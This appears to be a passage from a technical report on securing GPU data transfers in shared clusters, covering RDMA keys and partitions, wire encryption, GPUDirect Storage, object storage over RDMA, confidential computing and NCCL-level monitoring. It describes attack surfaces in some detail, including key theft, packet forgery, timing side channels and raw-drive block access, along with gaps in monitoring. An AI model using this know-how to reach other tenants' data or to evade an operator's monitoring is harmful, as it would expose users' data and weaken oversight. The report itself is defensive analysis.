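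Leaked remote keys may well be a more realistic danger than guessed ones. Zhu and colleagues list stolen keys, misconfiguration and overly broad memory regions as ways for one tenant to reach another's data. They recommend a separate protection domain for each tenant and remote keys that expire quickly, preferably with a DPU enforcing both. Their storage design would also pass the remote keys of GPU buffers to a storage server, but they have not built that part.

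Protection domains are a standard part of RDMA, and using more of them should not slow down transfers, but it does make more work for the software. Each registration belongs to one domain, so a server that shares a buffer with ten tenants, each in its own domain, has to register it ten times and keep track of ten keys. Many developers have avoided this work. Xing and colleagues report that Rothenberger and colleagues found many open-source systems that use one protection domain for everybody.

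Short-lived registrations add more delay because each one has to pin GPU memory again, which is slow. The delay might be tolerable for a 1 GiB transfer, but for a message of a few kilobytes, pinning would take far longer than the transfer.

Memory windows avoid most of this overhead. A program registers a large buffer once, then opens a window onto part of it with its own remote key. One type of window also limits access to a single queue pair. Closing the window cancels the key but leaves the memory pinned. Windows should also work on GPU memory, since they refer to an existing registration, but that too is an inference. Xing and colleagues looked at 13 publicly available RDMA systems and found none that used memory windows.

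NVIDIA has also added an option that lets the remote machine cancel a memory key. A well-behaved client could use this to give up its access as soon as it finishes. Someone who stole a copy of the key would not cancel it, so the owner still needs its own way to revoke the key.

### Separation at the switch

A switch can stop a forged packet before it reaches the victim's card, and a tenant with root access to a server does not control the switch. On InfiniBand, the operator has to enable partition enforcement in the switches. The switch port connected to each server then passes only packets from that server's own partitions. Without this setting, every forged packet reaches the receiving card, which still checks the partition key.

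The subnet manager also has to identify each server. It does this by a number stored on the server's card, and NVIDIA warns that a compromised card could report a false number. To guard against this, the operator can give the subnet manager a file that lists which card belongs on each switch port. Someone has to update the file whenever the cabling changes.

Slingshot, a supercomputer network from Hewlett Packard Enterprise, also separates tenants in its switches, using virtual network identifiers. *Closing the HPC-Cloud Convergence Gap* (2025) extends the permission checks on the hosts to individual containers and connects those checks to Kubernetes. An operator can then give each container access to its own tenant's virtual network instead of trusting everything on the server equally.

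Partitions and virtual networks don't stop one machine from impersonating another in the same group. Bedrock, a system by Xing and colleagues, addresses this on RoCE networks. Its programmable switches record the port for each client's address and drop packets from that address that arrive on any other port. Bedrock also distinguishes between programs on the same server. Software in each host's kernel replaces the receiver's queue pair number with the sender's, and the switch near the destination checks it and then restores the original. This catches the kind of forgery that *NeVerMore* demonstrated, but it requires programmable switches, trusted software on every host, and disabling one of the packet's two checksums.

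### Encryption on the wire

Encryption addresses the basic weakness of the keys, that anyone on the path can read and reuse them. If each packet also has a cryptographic authentication code, an outsider cannot forge a packet by guessing short numbers. InfiniBand and RoCE include neither protection by default. Taranov, Rothenberger and colleagues proposed sRDMA, which adds both to the RDMA protocol itself and has the network cards encrypt and authenticate the packets. They built it on programmable cards, and it would need support at both ends.

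Commercial network cards that support IPsec for RoCE are already available. An administrator sets a policy for each pair of network addresses, and the cards encrypt all traffic between those addresses without any changes to applications. In *NeVerMore*, Taranov and colleagues expected IPsec to stop all their attacks in which someone with administrator rights on another machine forged packets. One of those attacks used false congestion warnings to slow a connection from 2,713 to 0.04 megabytes per second.

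IPsec did not stop an attacker who shared the victim's network card. Taranov and colleagues set up an encrypted channel between two ConnectX-6 Dx cards and could still insert packets from an unprivileged account, because the card encrypted the attacker's packets with the same key as the victim's. They could also send false disconnection notices. IPsec therefore suits servers that each belong to one tenant. On shared servers, the encryption has to distinguish between users as well as machines.

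Google's PSP protocol can give each connection its own key. *The Computer System Trail* (2026) reports that many RDMA cards now include hardware encryption such as PSP, which needs no work from the CPU. For separate keys to close the gap that *NeVerMore* found, the card or the kernel would also have to stop one user from sending under another user's key.

The Ultra Ethernet Consortium, an industry group redesigning Ethernet for AI and supercomputing, published its first full specification in June 2025. It includes an optional security layer in which the machines working on a job share key material, so a network card doesn't have to store a separate key for each of thousands of connections. The machines have to trust each other, which is reasonable when the job belongs to one tenant. The specification defines what a card has to do, but it doesn't show how fast a given product will do it.

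Few measurements show how much encryption slows transfers, and the best come from a research card. The encryption in *RoCE BALBOA* added 25 nanoseconds of latency to each packet and did not reduce the card's speed of 100 gigabits per second. A server's CPU, using all 16 cores for the same encryption, reached about 3.6 gigabytes (29 gigabits) per second on very large buffers.

The prototype's result somewhat understates the overhead of encryption in a production system. The prototype used AES in ECB mode, a simple form of encryption that turns identical blocks of data into identical encrypted blocks and does not detect tampering. A production system would need a stronger mode with an authentication code, which takes up space in every packet. The same paper reports that the encryption hardware in NVIDIA's BlueField cards cannot encrypt data at the cards' full network speed. For an operator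 with 400-gigabit links, the main drawback of encryption may therefore be lost bandwidth rather than delay.

Encryption also leaves timing visible. Tsai and Zhang found that a ConnectX-5 card answered measurably faster when its internal cache already held a buffer's address or key information. *Pythia* showed that, on the ConnectX-4, one client could use such differences to work out whether another had recently accessed particular data. The attacker uses only its own valid keys, so it passes every check in the card. These tests, too, used ordinary memory rather than GPU memory. Cards cache the same kind of information for GPU buffers, so a similar leak is likely, but the delays of GPU memory might make it easier or harder to measure.

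## What changes when storage reads and writes GPU memory directly?

With GPUDirect Storage, a drive or network card moves a file's contents straight into GPU memory, but the kernel still handles each request. File permissions work as before, and the host can still log every read but no longer receives the contents. Some newer designs also bypass the kernel for requests, so file permissions no longer apply.

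### A read from a local drive

Suppose a program loads a model file from a drive into a GPU. Ordinarily, the kernel checks the user's permission when the program opens the file, as *Tearing Down the Memory Wall* (2020) describes. The drive then copies the data into the page cache, a part of host memory where the kernel keeps file contents. The CPU copies it from there into the program's buffer, and a CUDA call copies it to the GPU.

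GPUDirect Storage changes everything after the permission check:

1. The program opens the file, and the kernel checks the user's permission.
2. The program registers a GPU buffer with cuFile, NVIDIA's library for GPUDirect Storage, and asks it to read part of the file.
3. Linux file systems do not accept GPU addresses, so cuFile gives the kernel the address of a stand-in buffer in host memory.
4. The file system works out which blocks on the drive hold the data.
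5. Just before the transfer, a kernel module called nvidia-fs replaces the stand-in addresses with the GPU buffer's bus addresses.
6. The drive writes the data into GPU memory by DMA.

NVIDIA's *Accelerating IO in the Modern Data Center* describes the stand-in buffer as a workaround until Linux can handle GPU buffers itself. The buffer never holds the file, so a program that scanned it would not find the file's contents.

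On both routes, the kernel checks permission only when the program opens the file. If a tenant's virtual machine controls the drive, the tenant's own kernel does this check.

### Protections that need the content

According to NVIDIA, GPUDirect Storage works only if the CPU never has to examine or change the data. When a protection requires the CPU to do either, the operator must choose between that protection and the direct transfer.

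Software encryption usually prevents direct transfers between storage and GPU memory. If the host's file system encrypts files, the drive holds only encrypted data, and the CPU has to decrypt it before the GPU can use it. In a 2021 preview of GPUDirect Storage for Spectrum Scale, a file system for large clusters, IBM therefore sent encrypted and compressed files through host memory. Encryption inside the drive or on a storage server avoids this problem because the drive or server decrypts the data before it reaches the client. But data decrypted by a server then crosses the network unencrypted unless the network cards encrypt it again.

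Direct transfers to GPU memory can lose checksum protection. Lustre, a file system common on supercomputers, normally has the client calculate a checksum so that network corruption can be detected. A posted change turns this off for memory the CPU cannot read directly (Simmons (2021), in *[PATCH 07/15] lustre*). The transfer goes ahead without the check, and the code gives no warning.

Other checks partly make up for this loss. In another Lustre patch, Simmons notes that this checksum misses corruption in the page cache, which direct transfers skip anyway, and RDMA cards check each packet themselves. A program can also calculate a checksum on the GPU and store it with the data, but the operator then depends on each program to do so.

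Direct transfers affect malware and data-loss scanners differently depending on when they inspect data. A scanner that reads the whole file when a program opens it should still work, because it makes its own ordinary read. One that inspects data as it passes through host memory will miss anything transferred directly. Writes are harder to cover because a scanner can examine what a GPU has written only after it reaches storage.

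The kernel can log more about direct storage reads than about direct network transfers. *uGDS* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that every cuFile request passes through the file system, the kernel's block layer and the drive's kernel driver. The kernel can therefore record the process, file, position and length of each read, whereas with GPUDirect RDMA it can record only the setup. Existing audit rules may still miss these requests, because cuFile may not use the ordinary system call for reading, so an operator should test whether the rules catch them.

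### When the data goes through the host anyway

cuFile has a compatibility mode that copies data through a staging buffer in host memory. NVIDIA's *GDS cuFile API Reference* lists it as on by default. It applies when the file system does not support direct transfers or nvidia-fs is missing, and an administrator can also require it for all writes, for writes that do not line up with 4 KiB pages, or for small transfers on Lustre. With the mode off, a request that cannot go directly fails.

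Some data reaches host memory even on a system set up for direct transfers. File systems may store a very small file with its metadata, which the kernel reads into host memory. Some local file systems also buffer writes that extend a file, because they must allocate space first. A new checkpoint (a copy of a model's state during training) may therefore go through host memory when a program saves it, even if the program later loads the same file directly. As a result, a monitor that inspects host memory sees a skewed sample of the data being transferred.

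An operator can't rely on the configuration file to force all transfers through the host in compatibility mode, because a user can make a private copy of the file and point cuFile to it with an environment variable. Removing nvidia-fs is a stronger measure, but NVIDIA's *Magnum IO GPUDirect Storage* mentions statistics for transfers that use Linux's own peer-to-peer functions, so the operator would need to check that route too.

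Copying data through host memory reduces bandwidth. In a later post in the series that covered the address substitution, NVIDIA gives storage vendors' figures for an experimental setup with eight A100 GPUs and eight network cards in one server. Throughput was 152 to 178 GiB per second with GPUDirect Storage and 40 to 103 without it. These are the vendors' own results on hardware from 2020. Even the slower route may be fast enough for many jobs. 3FS, the file system of the AI company DeepSeek, does not place data directly in GPU memory, yet Zhu and colleagues report that it delivered a combined 6.6 TiB per second from 180 storage servers in production.

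A staging buffer can also be in another GPU's memory. If the drive and the target GPU are attached to different CPUs, cuFile may first put the data in a GPU near the drive and then move it to the target over NVLink. On a shared server, the operator should make sure a program can reach only its own tenant's GPUs.

### Network file systems and object storage

When files are on another server, the network card, instead of the drive, writes the data into GPU memory using GPUDirect RDMA. The storage server must also support RDMA. The client's kernel still handles each file request, so its permission checks and logs remain. The card also checks keys, as it does for any RDMA transfer.

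In object storage, the storage server controls access, because the client's kernel has no files to protect. A program requests a named object over HTTP, usually through S3, an interface Amazon introduced and many other suppliers support. The server checks a signature made with the user's secret key and decides whether to allow the request. The access check is the same with RDMA, but the object's data also bypasses the client's kernel.

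NVIDIA provides a library for this called cuObject. A download works as follows:

1. The client registers a GPU buffer and puts a description of it, called a token, in the header of an ordinary S3 request.
2. The server checks the request and chooses a machine that holds the object.
3. That machine connects to the client's network card and writes the object into GPU memory.
4. The server sends an HTTP reply with an empty body.

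For an upload, the storage machine reads the client's GPU memory instead. Either way, the client gives another machine access to its GPU memory, and that machine starts the transfer. The client's host can log only the HTTP request. With cuObject's type of connection, the client does not need to know in advance which storage machine will connect, so the host's setup records may not identify the storage machine either. Encrypting the HTTP connection would protect the request and the token but not the object, which travels over a separate path.

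The best place for an audit log is therefore the storage server. MinIO's object storage software sends the same event notifications for RDMA reads as for ordinary ones and counts the bytes and operations (MinIO, 2026). According to MinIO's *RDMA Acceleration*, the server refuses a request it cannot serve over RDMA. The client libraries then retry automatically over HTTP. A user may not notice, but MinIO's *Transfer Objects over RDMA* explains how to distinguish RDMA transfers from HTTP ones using the server's counters.

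A new data path can bypass checks that protected the old one. While developing its RDMA version, MinIO found that the server finished writing an uploaded object before it verified the signature. Anyone who knew a user's access key ID, which is not secret, could have written objects in that user's name. The stable release of 7 August 2026 verifies the signature first. MinIO states that no earlier release contained the RDMA code, but its preview builds had included RDMA since June, so some of them may have had the flaw.

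MinIO also had to extend its bandwidth limit to RDMA transfers, because the limit had worked only on ordinary network connections. The server now takes the size of a transfer from the stored object instead of the client's token. For RDMA transfers, it still doesn't check the SHA-256 content hash that an S3 request can carry, so a valid signature shows who made the request but does not tie it to the data that followed.

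Dell and HPE have also built cuObject into storage products. *An Update on Accelerated Object Storage for AI/ML* (Goldschmidt and Mether, 2026) describes a Dell test with 80 simulated chatbot users on a server with eight H100 GPUs. The server answered 5.25 queries per second with RDMA and 3.75 with ordinary S3. An industry group is still writing a common specification, so security checks may differ between suppliers.

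### Designs that skip the kernel

The kernel's work on each request adds little to the time a large transfer takes, but it makes up most of the time for a small one. *GeminiFS* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured 4 KB reads with GPUDirect Storage on two drives that respond in 4 and 15 microseconds. The reads took around 160 microseconds, even with large batches of requests.

BaM, a research system, avoids this by letting the GPU send requests to the drive. It puts the drive's command queues in GPU memory, where GPU threads add read and write commands, much as they do for a network card in GPU-initiated networking.

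File permissions no longer restrict access after this change, because only the file system records which blocks belong to which file and who may read them. The drive receives only block numbers. If another user's private file occupies blocks 5,000 to 6,000, the kernel would refuse to open it for a BaM program, but the program could request block 5,000 directly from the drive and read it. Qiu and colleagues point out that each process has access to the whole drive as a raw block device, without the file system's isolation.

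These changes come from removing the operating system's kernel from reads and writes, whichever processor sends the commands. In uGDS, the CPU still sends them, but the drive is detached from the kernel's driver and a program writes commands directly to it. The kernel helps only with setup. On an A100, Wei and colleagues measured uGDS at up to 12 times the bandwidth of GPUDirect Storage for batches of 8 KiB reads. But programs lose directories, file locks and ordinary file handles, and permission to open one device file gives a program access to the entire drive.

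uGDS also makes the IOMMU more important. Each command tells the drive which memory to read or write, and in uGDS the program fills in those addresses. Wei and colleagues ran their tests with the IOMMU off. On such a machine, a malicious program could in principle direct the drive to any memory on the host.

| Route | What starts each transfer | What a program needs for access | Where each read can be logged |
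|---|---|---|---|
| GPUDirect Storage | CPU, through the kernel | Permission for the file | Host kernel |
| Object storage over RDMA | Storage server, after an HTTP request | The server's approval | Storage server |
| uGDS | CPU, without the kernel | Access to the whole drive | The program itself |
| BaM | GPU | Access to the whole drive | The GPU program itself |

GeminiFS tries to let GPU programs use files while accessing the drive directly. The host's file system still creates and manages the files, and each file includes a map of the blocks it occupies. The GPU loads this map and then sends its own requests to the drive, which a modified driver lets the CPU use at the same time. A well-behaved GPU program can use the map to keep to its own files. Stopping a malicious one would also require checking the block numbers in the GPU's commands, because the drive doesn't compare them with the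 map. Until a system has such a check, giving each tenant a separate drive is safer.

### An object store on a BlueField-3 card

Another option is to move the storage client off the host, so that a tenant who controls the host does not control the client. Zhu and colleagues did this with DAOS, an open-source object store that also offers a file interface, by running its client on a BlueField-3 DPU in the compute server. They left the storage server's software unchanged. A small control channel handles authentication, opening files and the exchange of memory keys, while the data travels separately over RDMA or TCP.

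They compared the DPU with a host that had two 24-core AMD processors:

| Test | Host | DPU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 MiB blocks over RDMA, one drive | About 6.4 GiB/s | About the same |
| 1 MiB blocks over RDMA, four drives | 10–11 GiB/s | About the same |
| 4 KiB blocks over RDMA | Baseline | 20–40% fewer operations per second |
| 1 MiB reads over TCP, one drive | 5–6 GiB/s | 1.6–3.1 GiB/s |

The network switch carried only 100 gigabits (11.6 GiB) per second, so the four-drive test does not show whether the DPU could keep up on a faster link.

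The evidence for security is much less complete than the evidence for performance. Zhu and colleagues built the client that runs on the DPU and the separate control channel, but they only proposed separate protection domains for each tenant, short-lived memory keys, rate limits and encryption on the card. They did not evaluate these proposals or test the system with competing or hostile tenants.

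The prototype also doesn't send data to the GPU; all of it ends up in the DPU's own memory. If the storage server wrote directly into GPU memory, as in the planned version, software on the DPU could no longer inspect the content. OS2G, an earlier system the paper cites, runs an object-storage client on a DPU and sends the data from there to the GPU. Such a design keeps the data away from the host while still allowing it to be checked on the DPU.

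## Can direct transfers be combined with confidential computing?

Direct transfers cannot be combined with confidential computing in the software that NVIDIA documented in late 2025. Confidential computing uses hardware to hide data from a server's operator while a program is using it. It blocks outside devices from accessing the GPU's memory, but GPUDirect RDMA needs a network card to read and write that memory. In confidential mode, data for another server therefore goes through host memory in encrypted form. Newer hardware could make direct transfers possible, but the network card would probably have to become part of the protected environment.

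### Why the two conflict

With Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, the CPU can run a protected virtual machine and encrypt its private memory with a key that the host's software cannot obtain. Devices can use DMA only on pages that the virtual machine has marked as shared, and the host can read those pages too.

The design treats the operator as a possible attacker who controls the host's operating system and can watch the PCIe bus. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, point out that bus analysers, which record everything that crosses a PCIe connector, are common in the industry. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, cite the 2021 Hermes attack, which rebuilt neural networks from observed PCIe traffic. According to that paper's title, the copies had "lossless inference accuracy", meaning they were as accurate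 as the originals. With ordinary GPUDirect RDMA, model weights and training updates cross the same kind of bus unencrypted on their way to the network card.

NVIDIA introduced confidential mode with its Hopper GPUs, which include the H100. In this mode, most of the GPU's memory becomes a protected region, and a firewall blocks access to it through the BAR windows that direct transfers use. An exception for the network card would undermine this protection, because the host controls the card and a malicious host could use it to copy the GPU's memory.

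Confidential mode should also block GPU-initiated networking, in which a program running on the GPU starts the transfer itself. In this mode, the program cannot access memory outside the protected region, including the network card's doorbell, which it must write to in order to start a transfer. Gu and colleagues did not test this case.

### One transfer in confidential mode

Suppose a program in a protected virtual machine wants to send a buffer from its GPU to a GPU in another server. Gu and colleagues describe how data moves between a GPU and its virtual machine, and how protected virtual machines usually handle network traffic. Combining the two gives this route:

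1. The GPU encrypts the data and writes it to a staging buffer in shared host memory.
2. The virtual machine copies the data into its private memory, checks it for tampering and decrypts it.
3. The virtual machine encrypts the data again for the network, typically with TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic.
4. The network card reads the encrypted data from another shared buffer and sends it.
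5. The receiving card writes the data to shared memory in its own server.
6. The virtual machine there decrypts the data, encrypts it for its own GPU and puts it in a staging buffer.
7. The receiving GPU copies the data into its protected region and decrypts it.

The route takes three encryptions and three decryptions, and the CPUs do four of these six operations. The GPU and its driver agree on a shared secret at startup and derive their keys from it. They also count messages, so the receiver rejects any old message an attacker resends.

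This is slow. *Dissecting Performance Overheads of Confidential Computing on GPU-based Systems* (Yang, Sonji and Jog) reports at most 3.03 gigabytes per second between the virtual machine and the GPU, measured on an H100. At that rate, the last copy into the receiving GPU would take about 350 milliseconds for a 1 GiB buffer, compared with about 23 milliseconds for the whole direct transfer in the earlier example. Software could overlap some of the steps, but the slowest one would still limit the rate.

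Confidential mode rules out direct access to GPU memory, but the card could in principle still use RDMA between the two shared buffers, since it handles only encrypted data there.

### Which GPUs and modes this affects

NVIDIA's August release notes (2025) list GPUDirect RDMA as incompatible with both of the confidential modes NVIDIA then supported, one for a single GPU and one for eight. GPUDirect RDMA is not on the notes' separate list of features that a later release might enable. The *Secure AI Operations Guide* (NVIDIA, 2025), first issued that November, also lists GPUDirect RDMA as unsupported, without limiting this to particular GPUs.

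| GPUs | GPUs per protected virtual machine | Data between CPU and GPU | Data between GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100, H200, H20, H800) | 1 | Encrypted staging buffer | Not supported |
| Hopper server in "Protected PCIe" mode | 8 | Encrypted staging buffer | NVLink, unencrypted |
| Blackwell (B200, RTX PRO 6000) | 1 | Encrypted staging buffer | Not supported |
| Blackwell server (HGX B200, HGX B300) | Up to 8 | Encrypted staging buffer | NVLink, encrypted |

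The first three rows come from the August release notes. The last row combines Nertney and Mandakolathur's description with NVIDIA's later post on performance, *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*.

Even in Protected PCIe mode, GPUs cannot exchange data directly over PCIe. They must use NVLink, and NCCL is the only communication library that NVIDIA supports. The firewall should also stop a drive from writing into protected GPU memory. That would rule out GPUDirect Storage, although neither the release notes nor the operations guide mentions it.

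A job that spans several servers has to send traffic between them through the virtual machines' CPUs, which adds delay. Its developers can limit this delay by keeping the heaviest communication on NVLink within each server, but large training runs still have to combine updates across servers.

### How TDISP and IDE would replace the staging buffer

The intended solution is to let the GPU into the protected virtual machine's trusted environment so that it can read and write private memory directly. The GPU must first prove its identity through attestation. Each NVIDIA GPU has a secret key fused into the chip during manufacture and a certificate traceable to NVIDIA. The GPU signs a report containing 64 records of its firmware and settings. A verifier compares these records with reference values from NVIDIA and checks that the company has not revoked the certificates.

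Under the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP), a trusted component on the CPU checks the GPU and passes the evidence to the virtual machine, which decides whether to accept the device. If it does, the IOMMU allows the GPU to use DMA on that machine's private memory. Attestation already works this way with staging buffers, but the GPU does not get this direct access afterwards. The TDISP check is stricter than the ordinary IOMMU settings because the host cannot grant access by itself.

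With Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE), hardware at each end of the PCIe link encrypts the packets and detects changes to them, and a bit in each packet marks it as trusted traffic. A bus analyser would record only encrypted content, which should prevent an attack like Hermes. The CPU no longer has to encrypt the data in software or copy it into a shared buffer. Nertney and Mandakolathur note that the CPU and GPU must both support these protocols, and that any PCIe switch between them must be able to pass IDE traffic.

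### What a transfer between two servers would need

Admitting the GPU does not admit the network card. The card is a separate device, often under the operator's control, and IDE protects data only as far as the end of the PCIe link. For a direct transfer between two servers to be protected from end to end, several more things would have to be in place:

- Each network card would need to support attestation, TDISP and IDE, and the virtual machine in its server would have to accept it.
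- The GPU's firewall would have to let the accepted card reach protected memory, and the PCIe path between them would need encryption.
- The cards would have to encrypt the data again for the network, with keys that the operator cannot read.
- The two virtual machines would need to attest to each other before they shared those keys. Otherwise, one of them could send its data to an impostor.

Network encryption may be the easiest part. *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* reports that NVIDIA's DOCA software can encrypt traffic at up to 800 gigabits per second. But a network card that encrypts data has to handle it unencrypted first, so a flaw in the card's firmware could expose it. Even an accepted card would still have to check remote keys, or it could give the wrong remote machine access to the GPU.

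Another approach would avoid trusting the network card. Gu and colleagues describe how two GPUs can exchange data through the small part of GPU memory outside the protected region. The first GPU encrypts the data and leaves it there, and the second copies and decrypts it. A network card could in principle collect encrypted data from the same place, and the data would never enter host memory. The GPUs in the two servers would need shared keys and enough encryption capacity to keep up with the network. NVIDIA does not offer this extension of the GPU-to-GPU design.

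### Blackwell and Vera Rubin in late 2026

Blackwell's hardware arrived before the software it needed. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe TDISP and IDE as an option for Blackwell GPUs in one part of their August 2025 paper and as a future feature in another. Gu and colleagues report that in the following months Hopper and Blackwell both supported only staging buffers, according to the release notes for version 590 of NVIDIA's driver. Linux gained its first support for PCIe link encryption and device authentication in version 6.19, in February 2026, and its developers planned to add more in later versions.

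The tests in NVIDIA's performance post ran on a B300 server with driver 595, using Linux 6.17 on the host and 6.8 in the virtual machine. Both kernels are older than 6.19, so the tests probably used staging buffers too. By contrast, NVIDIA lists encrypted NVLink as a feature of its current Blackwell servers.

NVIDIA's next generation, Vera Rubin, extends the protection to a whole rack. VentureBeat reports that the Vera Rubin NVL72, announced at CES 2026, encrypts every bus across its 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, including NVLink. NVIDIA says the rack is now in full production, and its confidential computing product page lists Rubin as a supported platform. Eleven cloud providers, including CoreWeave and Microsoft Azure, are adopting NVIDIA's confidential computing, but customers may not yet be able to rent a protected Vera Rubin rack.

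Neither the announcement nor the production status establishes whether direct network transfers work with confidential computing. The rack contains ConnectX-9 network cards, but NVIDIA describes the protected domain as the rack's GPUs, CPUs and interconnects, and the product page does not mention GPUDirect RDMA. A job that fits in one rack has less need for that feature because its GPU traffic can stay on encrypted NVLink, but a training run across many racks still needs the network.

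### How much confidential mode slows programs

The slowdown depends mainly on how much data a program moves into and out of the GPU. Yang and colleagues tested an H100 NVL in a server with two Intel Xeon processors and TDX. NVIDIA tested the language model Qwen3.5-397B on Blackwell Ultra GPUs in an HGX B300 server, also with TDX.

| Workload | GPU | Change in confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| Memory copies in a range of benchmark programs | H100 NVL | 5.8 times as long on average |
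| Calculations on data already in GPU memory | H100 NVL | 0.48% longer on average |
| Training six image classifiers, 64 images at a time | H100 NVL | 24% lower throughput on average |
| Training the same classifiers, 1,024 images at a time | H100 NVL | 7.3% lower throughput on average |
| Generating text with Qwen3.5-397B | HGX B300 | 1.0–7.5% lower throughput |

The GPU calculates on unencrypted data, so calculation itself hardly slows down. Larger batches help because the GPU does more work each time the CPU sends it a task. Programs that let the GPU fetch pages from host memory on demand slowed down the most. Their calculations took about 189 times as long on average because each page had to be encrypted.

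NVIDIA advertises up to 98% of normal performance in confidential mode, but only two of the 14 combinations of prompt length and number of simultaneous requests in its table reached that figure. The average loss was 4.9% with 1,024-token prompts and 2.8% with 8,192-token prompts. These losses are small for a model of this size, but NVIDIA chose the workload and had tuned the software for that mode.

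None of these tests sent data between servers. Generating text needs little traffic between the CPU and GPU, but multi-server training would send every exchange over the slow staged route, so the single-server percentages should not be applied to a large training cluster. Newer software may narrow the gap somewhat. NVIDIA recommends version 3.5.0 or later of the encryption library OpenSSL, which makes better use of the CPU's vector instructions.

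### What independent researchers found

Gu and colleagues, at IBM Research and Ohio State University, examined confidential mode on an H100 with AMD processors. NVIDIA keeps much of the design secret, so they modified the open parts of its driver and recorded what passed through shared memory. They found several places where information leaked or an attacker might interfere, but they did not recover a user's data.

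The driver sends commands to a control processor on the GPU through a queue in shared memory. The commands are encrypted, but the queue's addresses, sequence numbers and position markers are not. A malicious host can follow the activity and could change the markers to reorder, repeat or skip commands. Transfers through this processor also took noticeably longer at 4,096 bytes than at 256 bytes or less, so their timing can reveal something about their size.

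Erasing GPU memory has a similar weakness. The driver signs its erase commands, so the host cannot alter them, but the signal that the GPU has finished is unprotected, so an attacker could tamper with it.

The firewall performed better. Gu and colleagues read the whole 16 MB window that contains the GPU's control registers. Turning on confidential mode reduced the share of reads that returned a non-zero value from 7.94% to 0.02%, or 1,042 locations. NVIDIA has not published what most of these registers do, so outsiders cannot tell whether those that still return non-zero values are harmless.

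The largest gap in Gu and colleagues' analysis is how model weights and training data, which customers most want to protect, are secured. This data travels through NVIDIA's closed CUDA software, so they could only infer how it is protected. They saw the software obtain encryption keys and call OpenSSL, which fits NVIDIA's description, but they could not verify the whole path. They also tested only one GPU at a time, without TDISP, so their results do not cover Protected PCIe mode, where someone able to tap the unencrypted NVLink connections might read or change data.

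The GPU's protection also depends on the CPU's, because the virtual machine holds both the data and the GPU's keys. An attacker who breaks into it gets both. Gu and colleagues cite a dozen studies that found flaws in SEV-SNP or TDX, the CPU features that protect the virtual machine. They reported their own findings to NVIDIA.

### Encryption also hides data from the operator's monitoring

Confidential mode brings back the staging buffer, but the operator can no longer inspect the data passing through it because that data is encrypted. A snapshot of the virtual machine's private memory doesn't reveal readable data either. The GPU driver runs inside the virtual machine, and the GPU turns off its performance counters and gives the server's management controller only general information about the card's health. An operator could restore the counters by starting the GPU in a developer mode, but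 attestation would then fail and alert the customer.

The operator can still measure how much data the network card sends, when, and to which address. The unprotected queue markers and timing differences could also reveal how busy a GPU is. Gu and colleagues want NVIDIA to close these leaks. That would strengthen the protection but leave the operator with less to monitor.

Software inside the virtual machine can monitor transfers much more easily. With GPUDirect RDMA disabled, all data for other servers passes through the virtual machine unencrypted, so a program there could inspect the content and log each transfer. But the customer normally controls that software.

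Attestation offers a partial solution. The operator and customer could agree on a virtual machine image that includes a monitoring program. The customer could inspect the program to confirm that it reports only what they agreed, such as traffic totals or destinations. The operator could then refuse network access to any machine whose attestation report does not match that image. This would give the operator reliable monitoring reports without access to the customer's data.

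This works only if the agreed image prevents the customer from disabling or bypassing the monitor. NVIDIA says attestation typically happens once, at startup, so a later break-in might not show up in the report. The GPU's own report covers its firmware and settings, not the model or program it runs. A matching report therefore shows that the agreed monitor was present at startup, and the operator has to rely on the monitor after that.

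NVIDIA's reference design gives the platform operator little role in such monitoring. According to NVIDIA, the model's owner controls the decryption keys and releases them only after attestation, while the data's owner controls the approved inputs, outputs and telemetry. Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026) reports that NVIDIA introduced Confidential Bare Metal on 21 October 2026. This option applies the protection to dedicated servers without a cloud provider's virtual machines, where the AI developer operates and verifies the environment itself. A provider that wanted internal monitoring would have to make it a condition of the rental and ask the developer for attestation evidence that the monitor was installed.

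## What can software on the host still observe and block?

Software on the host can record nearly every transfer a well-behaved program makes, including those a GPU starts, but usually not the data itself. A monitor can work at four points between the program and the network card: the communication library, the RDMA library beneath it, the kernel driver that handles setup, and the doorbell. Most existing tools are designed to find slow or faulty jobs, and few would still work against a program that tried to avoid them.

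### Logs from the communication library

Most AI training jobs communicate through NCCL, which can log its own operations. NVIDIA's *Enhancing Communication Observability of AI Workloads with NCCL Inspector* introduces a plugin that records collective operations, in which a group of GPUs exchange or combine data. One sample record describes an AllReduce, which adds up the GPUs' buffers and gives each GPU the total. The record contains the host's name, the process ID, the number of GPUs (eight), the buffer size (16 GiB) and the duration (62 milliseconds). It contains no network addresses and none of the data in the buffer.

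The record also lists two bandwidths, 277 and 485 gigabytes per second. The first is the buffer size divided by the time. The second is 1.75 times the first, because a GPU in a group of eight normally has to send 1.75 times the buffer size to complete an AllReduce. To compare these logs with the network card's counters, an operator would have to make the same conversion.

NVIDIA's *Real-Time Performance Monitoring and Faster Debugging with NCCL Inspector and Prometheus* describes a live mode, added in NCCL 2.30, that labels each measurement with the job, server and GPU and sends it to a dashboard. When NVIDIA deliberately restricted the network during a large training run, each GPU's computing speed fell from about 310 to 268 teraflops, and the dashboard showed network operations slowing at the same time. An investigator would learn more from the older mode, which writes a separate record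 for each operation, because the live mode groups message sizes into ranges and repeatedly overwrites its output file.

Even those records can have large gaps. In *Where Did My NCCL Calls Go?*, Laso, Salimi Beni and colleagues (2026) ran five types of collective operation on eight A100 GPUs in two servers. NCCL Inspector recorded 62–70% of the calls, depending on the type, and produced no file for some processes. It saves its records at intervals, so records of new operations can overwrite older ones that have not yet been saved. When the researchers trained an image classifier on 16 GPUs, NCCL Inspector recorded all 18,960 AllReduce calls but only 65% of the 18,544 Broadcast calls.

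Their own tool, ncclsee, buffers records until it can write them, and it missed nothing in these tests. None of the tools slowed communication noticeably, so complete logging at this level need not hurt performance much. The tests used NCCL 2.28.9, and later versions of NCCL Inspector may do better. But with the tested version, a missing record would not have been evidence that no transfer took place.

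The job itself loads NCCL Inspector at startup, through environment variables. AMD's *Using the RCCL Inspector plugin* describes the same setup for AMD's library, RCCL. The logs therefore cover only jobs that use one of these libraries and leave the plugin on. Baydamirli and Unat point out that NCCL Inspector also misses transfers that the GPU starts itself.

### Calls to the RDMA library

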